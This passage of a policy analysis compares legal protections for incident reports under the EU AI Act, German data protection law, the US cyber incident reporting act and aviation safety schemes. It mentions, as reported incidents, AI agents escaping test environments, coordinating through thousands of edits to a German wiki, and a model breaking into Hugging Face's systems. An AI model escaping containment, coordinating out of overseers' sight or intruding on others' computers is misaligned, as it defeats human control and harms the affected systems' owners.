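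OpenAI later filed a formal incident report about the German wiki that its agents had used as a message board. Independent researchers traced 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had OpenAI's report and was examining it, but would not say when it had arrived, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). The date matters because the Commission would have learned much less from a report sent after the researchers published than from one sent before.

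OpenAI may not have been required to file this report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and a wiki full of agents' messages is far from serious harm to property. He attributes the filing partly to a statement in the Code of Practice that reporting "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which he thinks means a company can survive filing a report.

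That overstates the statement's effect. It stops the Commission from treating a report as an admission of an infringement, but the Commission can still use the facts in the report as evidence. For example, a developer that reports that nobody was monitoring a test when its agents escaped has not admitted an infringement, but it has given the Commission a fact that could help prove one.

OpenAI did not file a formal report on another of its incidents, known as RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that, according to a Commission spokesperson, the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The article also notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. A developer can exploit that uncertainty by briefing officials informally, so that they are not surprised, without giving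 them a written account of causes and corrective measures.

The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in November that it had received incident reports but lacked an overall view, and had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A use restriction can make a company more willing to share what it knows, but it can't make up for poor monitoring.

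On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies to its questions. Since both companies had also described the break-ins publicly, the planned proceedings do not show that a confidential report led to an investigation. Other developers can still see that early briefings did not give either company immunity.

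It is also uncertain whether the Act covers the break-ins. It exempts some research and testing, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether models that escape a test environment fall outside it. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Developers could easily use this uncertainty as an excuse not to report.

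### Germany's restriction on breach notices

The GDPR requires an organisation that suffers a data breach to notify its regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. Sections 42(4) and 43(4) of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act forbid the use of either notice in criminal or fine proceedings against the notifier or the notifier's close relatives, unless the notifier consents.

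The rule grew out of the German constitutional right against self-incrimination. In 1981, the Federal Constitutional Court held that a bankrupt debtor had to answer questions about his affairs even if his answers revealed a crime, but that prosecutors could not use those answers against him without his consent. The legislature applied the same solution to data breaches when it introduced a duty to notify them in 2009, and kept it when the GDPR took effect in 2018. The rule then mattered more, because the GDPR raised the maximum fine in Germany from €300,000 per violation to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

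The German rule resembles the evidence ban in Moran's bill, but private plaintiffs can still use a notice. The regulator can also still order the company to fix its security, so the rule doesn't need a safety exception like the one in Moran's bill.

Derivative use is as uncertain under the German rule as under the American bill. German regulators usually conduct an administrative review before they open fine proceedings, and during that review they can demand documents and answers. If a company's notice mentions an unencrypted laptop, the regulator can ask for the company's encryption policy. The data protection provisions forbid officials to "use" the notice. The German insolvency statute contains the same verb, and its drafters meant to stop prosecutors from using a debtor's answers even as leads. If the verb means the same in both laws, regulators may be barred from using the encryption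 policy in fine proceedings. A narrower reading would exclude only the notice itself.

Two fines show what regulators have been able to penalize despite the restriction. In 2018 the regulator in Baden-Württemberg fined Knuddels, a chat platform, €20,000 for storing passwords unencrypted, although Knuddels had itself reported the hack that exposed them. The stolen data had already appeared online, so there was evidence of the breach outside the notice. The regulator said it kept the fine low because Knuddels had cooperated. In 2019 another German regulator fined a rehabilitation clinic for missing the 72-hour deadline. A company normally states in its notice when it discovered the breach, so if the restriction also covers fines for lateness, the regulator needs another source for that date. Moran's bill avoids this problem with an express exception for enforcing the reporting duty.

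### Whether companies benefit, and whether EU law allows it

The constitutional right behind the German rule belongs to individuals, and the Federal Constitutional Court held in 1997 that a company cannot claim it. Some lawyers conclude that the restriction benefits only individual notifiers, such as a doctor with her own practice. The rule's reference to the notifier's relatives supports this reading, since a company has none. But the statute protects whoever has to notify, without mentioning natural persons, and limiting it to individuals would leave most breach notices unprotected because they come from organisations. Including companies fits the wording better, though a court that gave more weight to the rule's origin could limit the protection to individuals.

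The dispute under EU law is whether Germany may restrict fines that the GDPR requires its regulators to be able to impose. Defenders of the rule rely on GDPR Article 83(8), which makes those fines subject to appropriate procedural safeguards under national law. Opponents reply that regulators are expected under the GDPR to consider whether the company notified the infringement, which would make little sense if a notified breach could not lead to a fine. A GDPR recital also states that a notification may lead the regulator to intervene. But intervention can mean an order to improve security, and a regulator can give a company credit for notifying without using the notice to prove the case against it.

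In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that member states may not add substantive conditions to GDPR fines. Germany can describe its restriction on using breach notices as a rule of procedure, which states have more freedom to set as long as they don't make enforcement ineffective. The restriction gives companies more protection than EU fundamental rights require, since *Orkem* protects them only from having to admit an infringement. For individuals, it is closer to the right to silence in *DB v Consob*. The ban on using notices in criminal trials is easier to defend than the ban in fine proceedings, because the GDPR leaves criminal penalties largely to national law.

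It would be hard to tell from notification figures whether the rule makes organisations more willing to report breaches. German regulators receive tens of thousands of breach notices a year, but so do regulators in the Netherlands, which has about a fifth of Germany's population. The totals depend on how regulators interpret the threshold for notifying, how well organisations detect breaches and how much they fear a fine for not reporting. Comparing figures from before and after 2018 wouldn't isolate the rule's effect either, because Germany kept the rule while the duty to notify became much broader and the fines much larger.

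### Reports on one event under several laws

The German restriction covers only notices under the GDPR. To protect incident reports under Article 73, Germany would need a similar clause in its law implementing the AI Act, and it is unclear whether that law has one. Such a clause would not help the developer of a general-purpose model, because a German statute cannot stop the Commission from using a report sent to the AI Office. The Irish data protection regulator normally supervises a company whose main EU establishment is in Dublin, and the German rule does not bind that regulator.

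A single incident could therefore produce both a protected document and an unprotected one. Suppose that in 2028 a German company's hiring software exposes applicants' files and also ranks the applicants by ethnic origin. The company sends a breach notice to its data protection regulator and an incident report to the market surveillance authority. If the German restriction protects companies at all, the regulator cannot use the notice to fine the company. But the market surveillance authority must inform the bodies that protect fundamental rights, which could include the same data protection regulator. If the incident report describes the exposed files, the regulator then has a second account of the breach, which the wording of the German restriction does not cover.

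White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the AI omnibus was part of a package the Commission published on 19 November 2025. Another part of the package proposed a single portal, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, where organisations could file incident reports required by several laws, including the GDPR and the EU's main cybersecurity directive. The portal would not cover reports under the AI Act, and the AI omnibus does not create it. The same proposal would give organisations 96 hours to notify the regulator of a data breach, and would require a notice only if the breach was likely to put people at high risk.

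The portal would save companies work, but it would not separate collection from enforcement, because the reports would still go to the authorities that can punish the sender. It could also weaken the German restriction. If a company used the same text for its breach notice and its cybersecurity report, a court would have to decide whether the restriction covered the text at every authority or only the copy filed under the GDPR. Without a common rule on how authorities may use the reports, a careful lawyer would still draft a separate account for each authority and put as little as possible in the unprotected ones.

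## US cyber incident reports that regulators may not use for enforcement

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 is the closest enacted model for a mandatory AI incident report that officials may not use against the company that files it. It goes further than the German rule on breach notices because it clearly protects companies as well as individuals, and it keeps the report out of private lawsuits. An organisation that does not report until the government subpoenas it loses much of this protection. But Congress left the details of the reporting duty to a regulation that had not taken effect in late 2026, so no organisation has yet had to file a report under the Act.

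### Who receives the reports and what they may do with them

The Act covers 16 sectors that the government calls critical infrastructure, including energy, health care, finance and information technology. An organisation will have to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. Both reports go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps organisations defend their networks but has no general power to regulate them. CISA must check each report for links to a continuing attack and, where it can, issue anonymised warnings.

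CISA is therefore a separate collector, but another section of the statute requires it to make each report available within 24 hours to the appropriate federal agencies, which may include the reporter's own regulator. So the reporter has to rely on the limits that section 681e of title 6 of the U.S. Code places on use of the report.

| Who wants the report | What section 681e allows |
|---|---|
| A journalist or competitor | No access through federal, state or local public-records laws |
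| A customer suing over the breach | No access through discovery and no use in court, but the customer can still seek records that the company created for other purposes |
| A federal, state or local regulator | No use against the reporter of information obtained solely through the report, but the regulator may draw on it when writing cybersecurity rules |
| A federal prosecutor | Use in investigating crimes that arise from the incident, but not as evidence at trial |

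The clause that lets prosecutors use the reports covers any "offense arising out of a cyber incident" and does not exclude offences by the reporter, though Congress presumably had hackers in mind. A prosecutor who suspected a manager of covering up a breach could use the company's report as a lead and then prove the case from emails.

The clause that lets prosecutors use reports rarely matters for cyber incidents because the reporting organisation is usually the victim. In an AI incident, the reporter's own model may be the attacker, as in the Hugging Face break-in. If an AI law copied the clause, prosecutors could use a developer's report of such an attack to investigate the developer.

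### What "solely" leaves open

The ban on regulatory use applies to information "obtained solely through reporting directly to the Agency". "Solely" describes how the government got the information, so the ban still covers that information when a regulator's case also relies on other evidence.

Suppose ransomware shuts down a gas company's billing system, and the company tells CISA that the attackers used a remote login protected only by a password. A newspaper reports the shutdown but not the login. The state utility regulator may use the shutdown in a penalty case because it also learned of the shutdown from the newspaper, but it may not use what the company told CISA about the login. It would be a mistake to read the rule as letting the regulator use both facts once it adds the newspaper story to its file.

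As under Moran's bill, it is unclear whether the regulator may follow up on what it read in a report, for instance by demanding the login records. Neither the Act nor the bill mentions such derivative use, and the courts have had no mandatory reports to rule on.

The records themselves would probably still exist. Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026) reports that CISA has proposed making organisations keep records related to a reported incident for two years. As in Moran's bill, the discovery ban covers only the report and documents created solely for it, so a plaintiff who knew to ask for the login records could get them.

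Filing a protected report also does not keep the incident secret. A publicly traded company must disclose a material cyber incident to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within four business days of determining that it is material, and Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that the new law leaves SEC disclosure duties in effect. The SEC filing is public, so regulators can use the facts in it despite the ban. The ban still covers details that appear only in the report to CISA, perhaps including how the attackers got in. It may protect privately owned companies more, because they do not have to make such a filing.

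Companies that must report the same breach to several agencies would like to file a single report, but they could then lose the protection against enforcement use. A regulator may use CISA reports for enforcement if it expressly lets companies meet its own reporting rules by filing with CISA. A company may also not have to report to CISA at all if it sends a substantially similar report to another federal agency that has agreed to share it, as Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) explain in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*. The ban on enforcement use would not apply to that agency, because it would have the information directly from the company, so a careful lawyer might prefer to keep filing two reports.

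### What happens to an organisation that stays silent

If CISA has reason to believe that an organisation has failed to report an incident, section 681d of the U.S. Code lets it ask for information. If the organisation does not answer adequately within 72 hours, CISA's director may issue a subpoena, and a court can punish a refusal to comply as contempt.

An answer to CISA's first request for information gets the same protection as a report filed on time, but a response to a subpoena does not. If CISA's director finds that the subpoena response may justify a regulatory penalty or a prosecution, the director may send it to the Attorney General or the appropriate federal regulator, who may use it for either purpose. An organisation that CISA has caught failing to report thus has a strong reason to answer before it receives a subpoena.

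The company has much less reason to report before CISA asks. In the earlier example, the sanction was $50 million, a report cost $0.5 million to prepare, and a use restriction cut to 10% the chance that a report led to the sanction. Suppose also that CISA would notice 20% of hidden incidents, nobody else would notice any, and responding to a subpoena would always lead to the sanction.

| What the company does | Expected cost |
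|---|---|
| Reports within 72 hours | 0.1 × 50 + 0.5 = $5.5m |
| Stays silent, but answers if CISA asks | 0.2 × 5.5 = $1.1m |
| Stays silent until CISA issues a subpoena | 0.2 × 50 = $10m |

The easiest course for a company is to wait and see whether CISA notices. Section 681d sets no fine for missing the deadline, and a company that waits can still get full protection by answering CISA's first request. Some companies will report promptly anyway because they want CISA's help or don't want to break the law. A legislature that copied this system for AI could give other companies a reason to report promptly by fining late reporters, as the AI Incident Reporting Act would, or by protecting only reports that arrive before the government asks for them.

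CISA will probably issue few subpoenas. Its director cannot delegate the decision to issue one, and must consider how hard it was for the organisation to tell whether the incident was reportable. CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Section 681d exempts state and local governments, so CISA could not subpoena a city that concealed an attack on its water system.

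### The delayed rule

CISA published its proposed rule in April 2024. It missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 for the final rule and then its own target of May 2026, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). It also missed its next target, September 2026, and sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October, where it remained in late November. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

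The government has not released the draft final rule, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026), so the public doesn't know what CISA has changed since 2024. More than 1,200 people took part in CISA's public meetings on the proposal in June 2026. Many wanted CISA to stop covering organisations based on size alone, and several warned that it would be overwhelmed by reports of little value. Others worried that thieves might get hold of descriptions of so many unrepaired weaknesses if they were collected in one place. Fein and colleagues report that CISA repeatedly asked for alternative wording but did not commit to narrowing the rule. The limits on enforcement use are in the Act itself, so CISA can't remove them by regulation.

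For now, most private organisations that report incidents to CISA do so voluntarily. The Act gives these reports the same protection as mandatory ones. In November CISA introduced a more detailed form for voluntary reports, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

There is no evidence yet on whether the use restriction makes organisations more likely to comply with the duty to report, because that duty has not taken effect. Once it does, CISA must publish each year how many requests and subpoenas it has issued. Those figures will show how often CISA suspected an organisation of failing to report, but not how many incidents it never heard about. To estimate the reporting rate, researchers would need an independent count of incidents, perhaps from insurers or from the websites where ransomware gangs name their victims.

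### When protection for voluntary sharing lapsed

The older Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provides some indirect evidence. It protects companies that voluntarily share signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious website, with the government or one another. It shields them from some lawsuits, antitrust claims and public-records requests, and lets federal agencies use the information only for cybersecurity purposes, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) describes the 2015 and 2022 Acts as complementary. Companies continually exchange information under the 2015 Act to prevent attacks, whereas the 2022 Act requires occasional reports on past attacks.

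Congress has let the 2015 Act lapse twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The current extension runs to 11 December 2026. A defence bill that the House has passed would renew the Act through 2035. But Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, will not support a long renewal without a ban on officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

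Information that companies had shared before the first lapse stayed protected, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) advised at the time. The February 2026 renewal was retroactive to 30 September 2025, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). But companies deciding in October 2025 whether to share information could not have counted on a retroactive renewal.

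Accounts conflict on whether information sharing fell during the first lapse. About a month into it, CISA official Nick Andersen told reporters that sharing was "holding steady" (The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025)). Michael Centrella, head of public policy at the security company SecurityScorecard, wrote in CyberScoop's *CISA’s expiration leaves a dangerous void in US cyber collaboration* (2025) that the volume shared through formal channels had fallen by more than 70%. He cited "preliminary data" from unnamed industry groups and federal partners.

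The 70% figure deserves little weight. *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that sharing slowed but did not collapse, even though a collapse would have strengthened its argument for making the law permanent. The security chief of a health-industry sharing group saw less willingness to give information to the government, and a software trade association reported that lawyers had become more involved. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, said a year after the first lapse that he had not seen "too much change", according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share.

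Even a reliable figure for the drop would be hard to interpret, because the first lapse coincided with a federal government shutdown. CNAS notes that federal agencies also seemed to be sharing less information. Companies may have shared less because their lawyers were nervous, or because fewer officials were at work to receive reports and reply.

The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general published better figures on CISA's automated sharing system in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), just before the first lapse. The figures show how much sharing can change while legal protection stays the same.

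| Year | Participating organisations | Items shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The 2015 Act was in force throughout. The number of items shared collapsed in 2022 because one federal participant that had supplied about 9 million left the system. It recovered in 2024 because one private company joined and contributed more than 8 million. Without that company, the 2024 total would have been below 2.3 million. The inspector general criticised CISA for doing too little to recruit participants. Legal protection may have been necessary for some participants, but it was not enough to keep most of them in the system.

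This evidence may understate how much protection matters for incident reports. The address of a malicious website reveals little about the company that shares it, while an incident report may show that the company left a login poorly protected. A company's lawyer would have more reason to object to sending the report, so a promise not to use it for enforcement could matter more.

Information about AI may also be more sensitive than ordinary threat data. According to Bureaucracy Times, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in November 2026 that experts saw uncertainty over liability as a key reason companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools. The 2015 Act does not specifically address AI. Daniel told Roll Call that its definitions could arguably cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he wants Congress to add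 newer threats such as the use of distillation to copy another company's model.

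## Aviation safety reports and protection from penalties

Since the 1950s, aviation regulators have several times granted, withdrawn and restored immunity for people who report their own mistakes. The record therefore provides some evidence of how reporting changes when protection changes, which the American cyber law can't yet offer. However, the counts of reports are patchy, and other things usually changed at the same time.

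### Immunity for near collisions

A near midair collision has no fixed definition. In *Aviation Safety*, Moore (1987) told Congress that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counted any encounter that a pilot or crew member believed was one, whatever the distance between the aircraft. Often one of the pilots has broken a rule, so both may prefer not to report it.

Some American airlines set up anonymous schemes in the 1950s to collect reports of near misses, but pilots feared federal discipline and the schemes failed. The Civil Aeronautics Board responded by granting immunity. According to an official chronology quoted in *FAA History Lesson* (Brown, 2008), the government could still punish violations it had learned of by other means. The Board ended the scheme after about three years because it thought more reports would only repeat what it already knew, according to an FAA notice.

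For the next few years the FAA collected reports without immunity. It came to believe that many pilots were staying silent for fear of punishment and that those who did report often left out anything useful. The agency therefore made a much broader promise in its *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968). If anybody reported a near collision during 1968, the FAA would take no action against anyone involved, including a pilot who had not reported it, even if its own investigation later uncovered a violation.

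The FAA extended its offer of immunity twice. According to FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969), it wanted to measure whether the changes it had made after the first year's findings were working. It ended the immunity on 31 December 1971, after deciding that later reports merely confirmed those findings, according to Brown's *FAA History Lesson* (2007). It kept asking for reports, and in *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) it said its response would be corrective rather than disciplinary, but it no longer promised immunity.

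A good test of the immunity's effect would compare reports from 1967, 1968 and 1972, but the evidence for the years before and after the immunity is only qualitative. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, writes that reports "fell dramatically" once the immunity ended and that the FAA then abandoned the system because it received so few. He gives no count, and he writes that the immunity lasted about a year, although the FAA's circulars show that it lasted four. *A Statistical Evaluation of Aircraft Collision-Hazard Warning System Techniques* (1970) gives a rough estimate of more than 2,000 reported near collisions a year during the immunity period. The table compares this estimate with later official figures from Moore and from *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard*.

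| Year | Did the FAA offer immunity for reports made to it? | Near collisions reported |
|---|---|---|
| About 1969 | Yes | More than 2,000 (estimate) |
| 1980 | No | 568 |
| 1983 | No | 286, later revised to 475 |
| 1984 | No | 299, later revised to 589 |
| 1985 | No | 758 |

The drop after 1969 is large enough to suggest that immunity mattered, but it doesn't show how much, because other things changed too. A new postage-free report form arrived with the immunity in 1968, and the FAA cancelled it on the day the immunity ended. Controllers also stopped asking pilots over the radio whether they intended to file "an official near midair collision report", a question that might have discouraged them from reporting. The FAA (1969) put the study on the cover of its magazine, so more pilots probably knew about it. By 1980, pilots could report to NASA instead, with some protection.

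The revisions for 1983 and 1984 added reports the FAA had missed and had nothing to do with pilots' willingness to report. Until 1985 the FAA's database contained only reports that its inspectors had investigated, and some field offices never sent theirs to Washington. The agency had been citing the falling numbers as evidence that flying was as safe as it had been before 1981, when the government fired about three-quarters of the air traffic controllers after a strike. A consumer group, the Aviation Consumer Action Project, obtained the raw reports from three of the FAA's nine regions through the Freedom of Information Act and found many that the agency had not counted. If Congress had exempted the reports from public-records law, as several AI bills would, the mistake might have lasted longer.

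Incident reports can miss dangerous events even when every report is counted. The FAA found that most of the hazardous near misses reported in 1968 happened in crowded airspace near large airports with air traffic control. The National Transportation Safety Board found that most of that year's 38 midair collisions happened in uncongested airspace, at or near airports without air traffic control. A regulator that relied on the reports alone would have misjudged where most collisions happened. Immunity may bring in more reports from people who already notice near misses, but it does little to reveal those that pilots don't notice.

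In May 1971 the British member of parliament Norman Tebbit asked the government to suspend discipline for a trial period to find out how common near misses were. A minister refused and said there was "no evidence" that the possibility of discipline deterred pilots from reporting. Tebbit answered that controllers had told him it did (Hansard, 1971). The trial would have helped to settle whether discipline deterred reporting.

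### Why the FAA handed its programme to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same air traffic control instruction several weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountaintop. The United crew told their company, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

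In May 1975 the FAA began a broader reporting programme that covered any unsafe condition. It promised not to discipline people who reported promptly, except for accidents, crimes, reckless flying, gross negligence or willful misconduct. The programme attracted few reports. Most aviation organisations opposed it, including the Air Line Pilots Association, which wanted a third party to handle the reports. Eisenbraun traces part of their distrust to the near-collision study, for which pilots and controllers had supplied the data. Many of them believed that the FAA had then manipulated the results or left some out, so they feared how the agency would use its findings as well as being punished.

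The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to redesign the programme and run it. The pilots' and controllers' organisations agreed to recommend it to their members after winning two changes that kept airline names and aircraft makes and models out of the database. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first quarter (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*). This was roughly ten times the volume the FAA had received. The system settled at more than 5,000 reports a year, compared with the 2,000 its designers had expected.

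This is better evidence than the near-collision counts, because the FAA had offered much the same waiver of discipline in 1975 and people had not trusted it. The waiver therefore can't explain a tenfold rise from one year to the next. But the move to NASA brought a new recipient, the removal of names and the endorsement of the unions all at once, so the counts can't show how much each contributed to the rise.

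### How the NASA system works

The FAA still pays for the system, and NASA administers it. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew may report anything they think compromised safety. A lawyer or pilot first screens each report for crimes and accidents. Reports of crimes go to the Justice Department and reports of accidents go to the National Transportation Safety Board, both with the reporter's name attached. An analyst reads the rest and may call the reporter with questions. In the early years, NASA needed to call about 16% of reporters and reached about 70% of those.

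The analyst then removes everything that could identify the reporter. A detachable strip with the reporter's name is mailed back to them as the only proof that they filed. *Secret is safe*, from the pilots' association AOPA, reports that the database is therefore full of incidents at "ZZZ", the code for any location that might identify someone.

Two separate rules protect the reporter from the FAA. The first is a use restriction. Section 91.25 of the Federal Aviation Regulations bars the FAA from using a report to NASA, "or information derived therefrom", in any enforcement action, except for information about accidents and crimes. The quoted phrase covers derivative use, which Moran's bill and the cyber-incident law leave unsettled. It seldom matters much in practice, since NASA does not give the FAA a name to follow up.

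The other rule is a waiver of penalties, for cases in which the FAA learns of a violation from somebody else. Reynard, in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, who directed the system from 1980 to 1996, sets out the conditions. The FAA may record that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend his or her licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
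- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years
- the pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within 10 days

Unlike the use restriction, the waiver gives pilots a selfish reason to report. Suppose a pilot strays from her assigned altitude. There is a 10% chance that a controller will tell the FAA, and a suspension would cost her $10,000 in pay. If she says nothing, her expected loss is $1,000. With only the use restriction, her report can't hurt her, but she still expects to lose $1,000 and has spent half an hour on a form. With the waiver, filing the report reduces her expected loss to almost nothing.

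### The dispute over the waiver

The waiver was broader until 1979. One timely report protected everyone involved in an incident, and the FAA dropped its investigation when it learned that a report existed. In March 1979, FAA Administrator Langhorne Bond announced that he would abolish the waiver and keep only the ban on using the reports. He said that in 1976 and 1977 the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots and had been unable to take another 116, about a quarter of the total, because of the immunity. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they thought they might have come close to a violation.

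Bond also argued that the FAA learned little from the reports, but the first quarter's results suggest otherwise. NASA had issued 130 bulletins about possible hazards and received 108 responses, and in 70 of those cases somebody was taking action. Pilots' groups admitted that people abused the waiver but thought its benefits outweighed the abuse. John Burton, the congressman whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, found that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA missed its 45-day deadline for asking NASA whether anyone had reported the incident.

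The two sides compromised on rules that took effect in July 1979 and remain roughly the same today. The waiver now covers only the person who files, and the FAA finishes its investigation. In exchange, the FAA wrote the ban on using reports into its regulations.

Reports apparently did not fall after July 1979, as they should have if the broad waiver had been the main reason people reported. NASA had received 16,000 reports by March 1979, or about 5,500 a year. By some time in 1980 it had more than 25,000 (Cheaney and Billings, *Application of the Epidemiological Model in Studying Human Error in Aviation*), which implies a rate at least close to the old one. By 1997 NASA was receiving about 32,000 a year (*The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, 1997).

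The steady total could hide a fall in the number of incidents reported. Under the old rule one report protected the whole crew, but now each member has to file, so three reports may describe one event. Controllers' share of reports also fell, from 44.5% in the early years to about 3% in March 1996 (83 of 2,568), according to CALLBACK's *Bill Reynard A Lawyer for All Seasons* (1996). The 1981 strike may have contributed, since most of the controllers who had learned to use the system lost their jobs.

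Reynard concluded that a reporting system might succeed without a waiver of penalties, but that a ban on using the reports for enforcement was essential. He had an interest in defending his programme, though the events of 1979 fit his view fairly well. He also doubted that compulsory reports would be as good as voluntary ones. He thought a duty to report might produce more reports, but that people unsure how the government would use their words would give superficial answers.

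### Compulsory reports in Denmark and the European Union

A 2001 Danish law made it an offence for air traffic controllers and other aviation staff not to report specified incidents, but exempted those who reported within 72 hours from penalties. It also made it an offence to leak a report. The exemption did not cover accidents, sabotage or mistakes due to drink or drugs.

Commonly quoted figures put reports from Danish air traffic controllers at about 15 in the year before the law and more than 900 in the year after. Changes in Danish flying could not plausibly explain that increase. But the law introduced the duty to report and the protection from penalties together, so the figures don't separate their effects. A new system also brings in reports of minor events that nobody would have written up before. The 15 may have been mostly serious losses of separation between aircraft, in which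 case the two totals count different things.

Reports rose similarly in the United States a decade later. According to AVweb's *Sharp Increase In Reported Near Misses*, reports of aircraft passing too close together increased from 1,895 in the year ending September 2011 to 4,394 the following year. The FAA had just let controllers report without fear of punishment, but it had also introduced automated detection at some facilities. The agency attributed the increase to better reporting, but government auditors were not convinced that this explained all of it.

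EU Regulation 376/2014 applied a version of the Danish approach across Europe from November 2015. Pilots, controllers, engineers and certain other staff must report listed occurrences within 72 hours, normally to their employer, which has another 72 hours to tell the authorities. Neither the authorities nor the employer may use the information to attribute blame or liability, or for any purpose other than aviation safety. This purpose limitation is much stricter than the AI Act's. Governments also may not bring proceedings over unintentional violations they know about only because someone reported them.

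The protection has two main exceptions. The first is wilful misconduct. The second, the regulation's version of gross negligence, is a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional care, if this causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. A controller who misheard a call sign is protected, but one who left a busy screen unattended to watch football may not be. National criminal law still applies, so in some countries a prosecutor could pursue a case that an aviation regulator could not.

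The regulation required the European Commission to publish an evaluation by November 2020, covering in particular what the rules had done to reduce accidents and deaths. That effect is hard to measure because fatal airline accidents in Europe are so rare that one crash can reverse a trend. A rise in reports would also be hard to interpret, because it would reflect the duty to report as much as the protection from penalties.

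### Whether the lesson applies to AI developers

Proposals for AI that cite aviation usually mean the NASA system, and parts of it would transfer well. In the earlier example of an escaped model, a manager let engineers switch off a network filter to save time. An engineer who could report this to a neutral office, without naming herself or the company, would be in much the same position as a co-pilot who saw the captain miss an altitude. More than 70% of NASA's reports contain an admission of human error, and Reynard found that most reporters were frank about their own mistakes. AI developers' reports to governments rarely contain such admissions.

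The FAA's promise of immunity in 1975 was sincere, but people still would not report to an office that could punish them. For the same reason, the use restriction in Moran's bill may not be enough to reassure developers, at least until they have seen the government honor it.

One argument against the comparison is that the NASA system protects reports of near misses but not reports of accidents or crimes. Mandatory AI reports mostly concern incidents that have already caused serious harm, or in which a model has broken into someone's computers. If an AI law copied section 91.25 word for word, it might not protect a developer who reported something like the Hugging Face attack, since unauthorised access to a computer can be a crime.

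AI reports would also be much harder to anonymize. NASA can delete the airline, aircraft type and airport from a report of two tired pilots misreading a clearance and still have a useful account. Hundreds of crews could have written it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends that reports on AI agents include message histories, connected systems and execution logs, which would immediately identify most frontier developers.

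Pilots and AI companies also have different motives for reporting. Pilots are on board the aircraft and, as Reynard observed, face the danger of an accident themselves, so they have every reason to want other crews to avoid the same mistake. An AI company may want the same for other companies, but its rivals also benefit from whatever it discloses, and it has to consider its customers and investors.

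The most important difference is that aviation's best-known protections are for individuals. The EU regulation defines a "reporter" as a natural person and protects reporters partly from their own employers, who may not punish staff for what they report. The NASA waiver likewise protects a pilot's licence. The state gives up little by granting it, because a pilot who escapes a 30-day suspension for an honest mistake has not profited from the mistake. A developer that escapes a fine for skipping a safety test, by contrast, may have gained months on its competitors. It can also have its lawyers write the report, and choose what to disclose by weighing the fine against the revenue.

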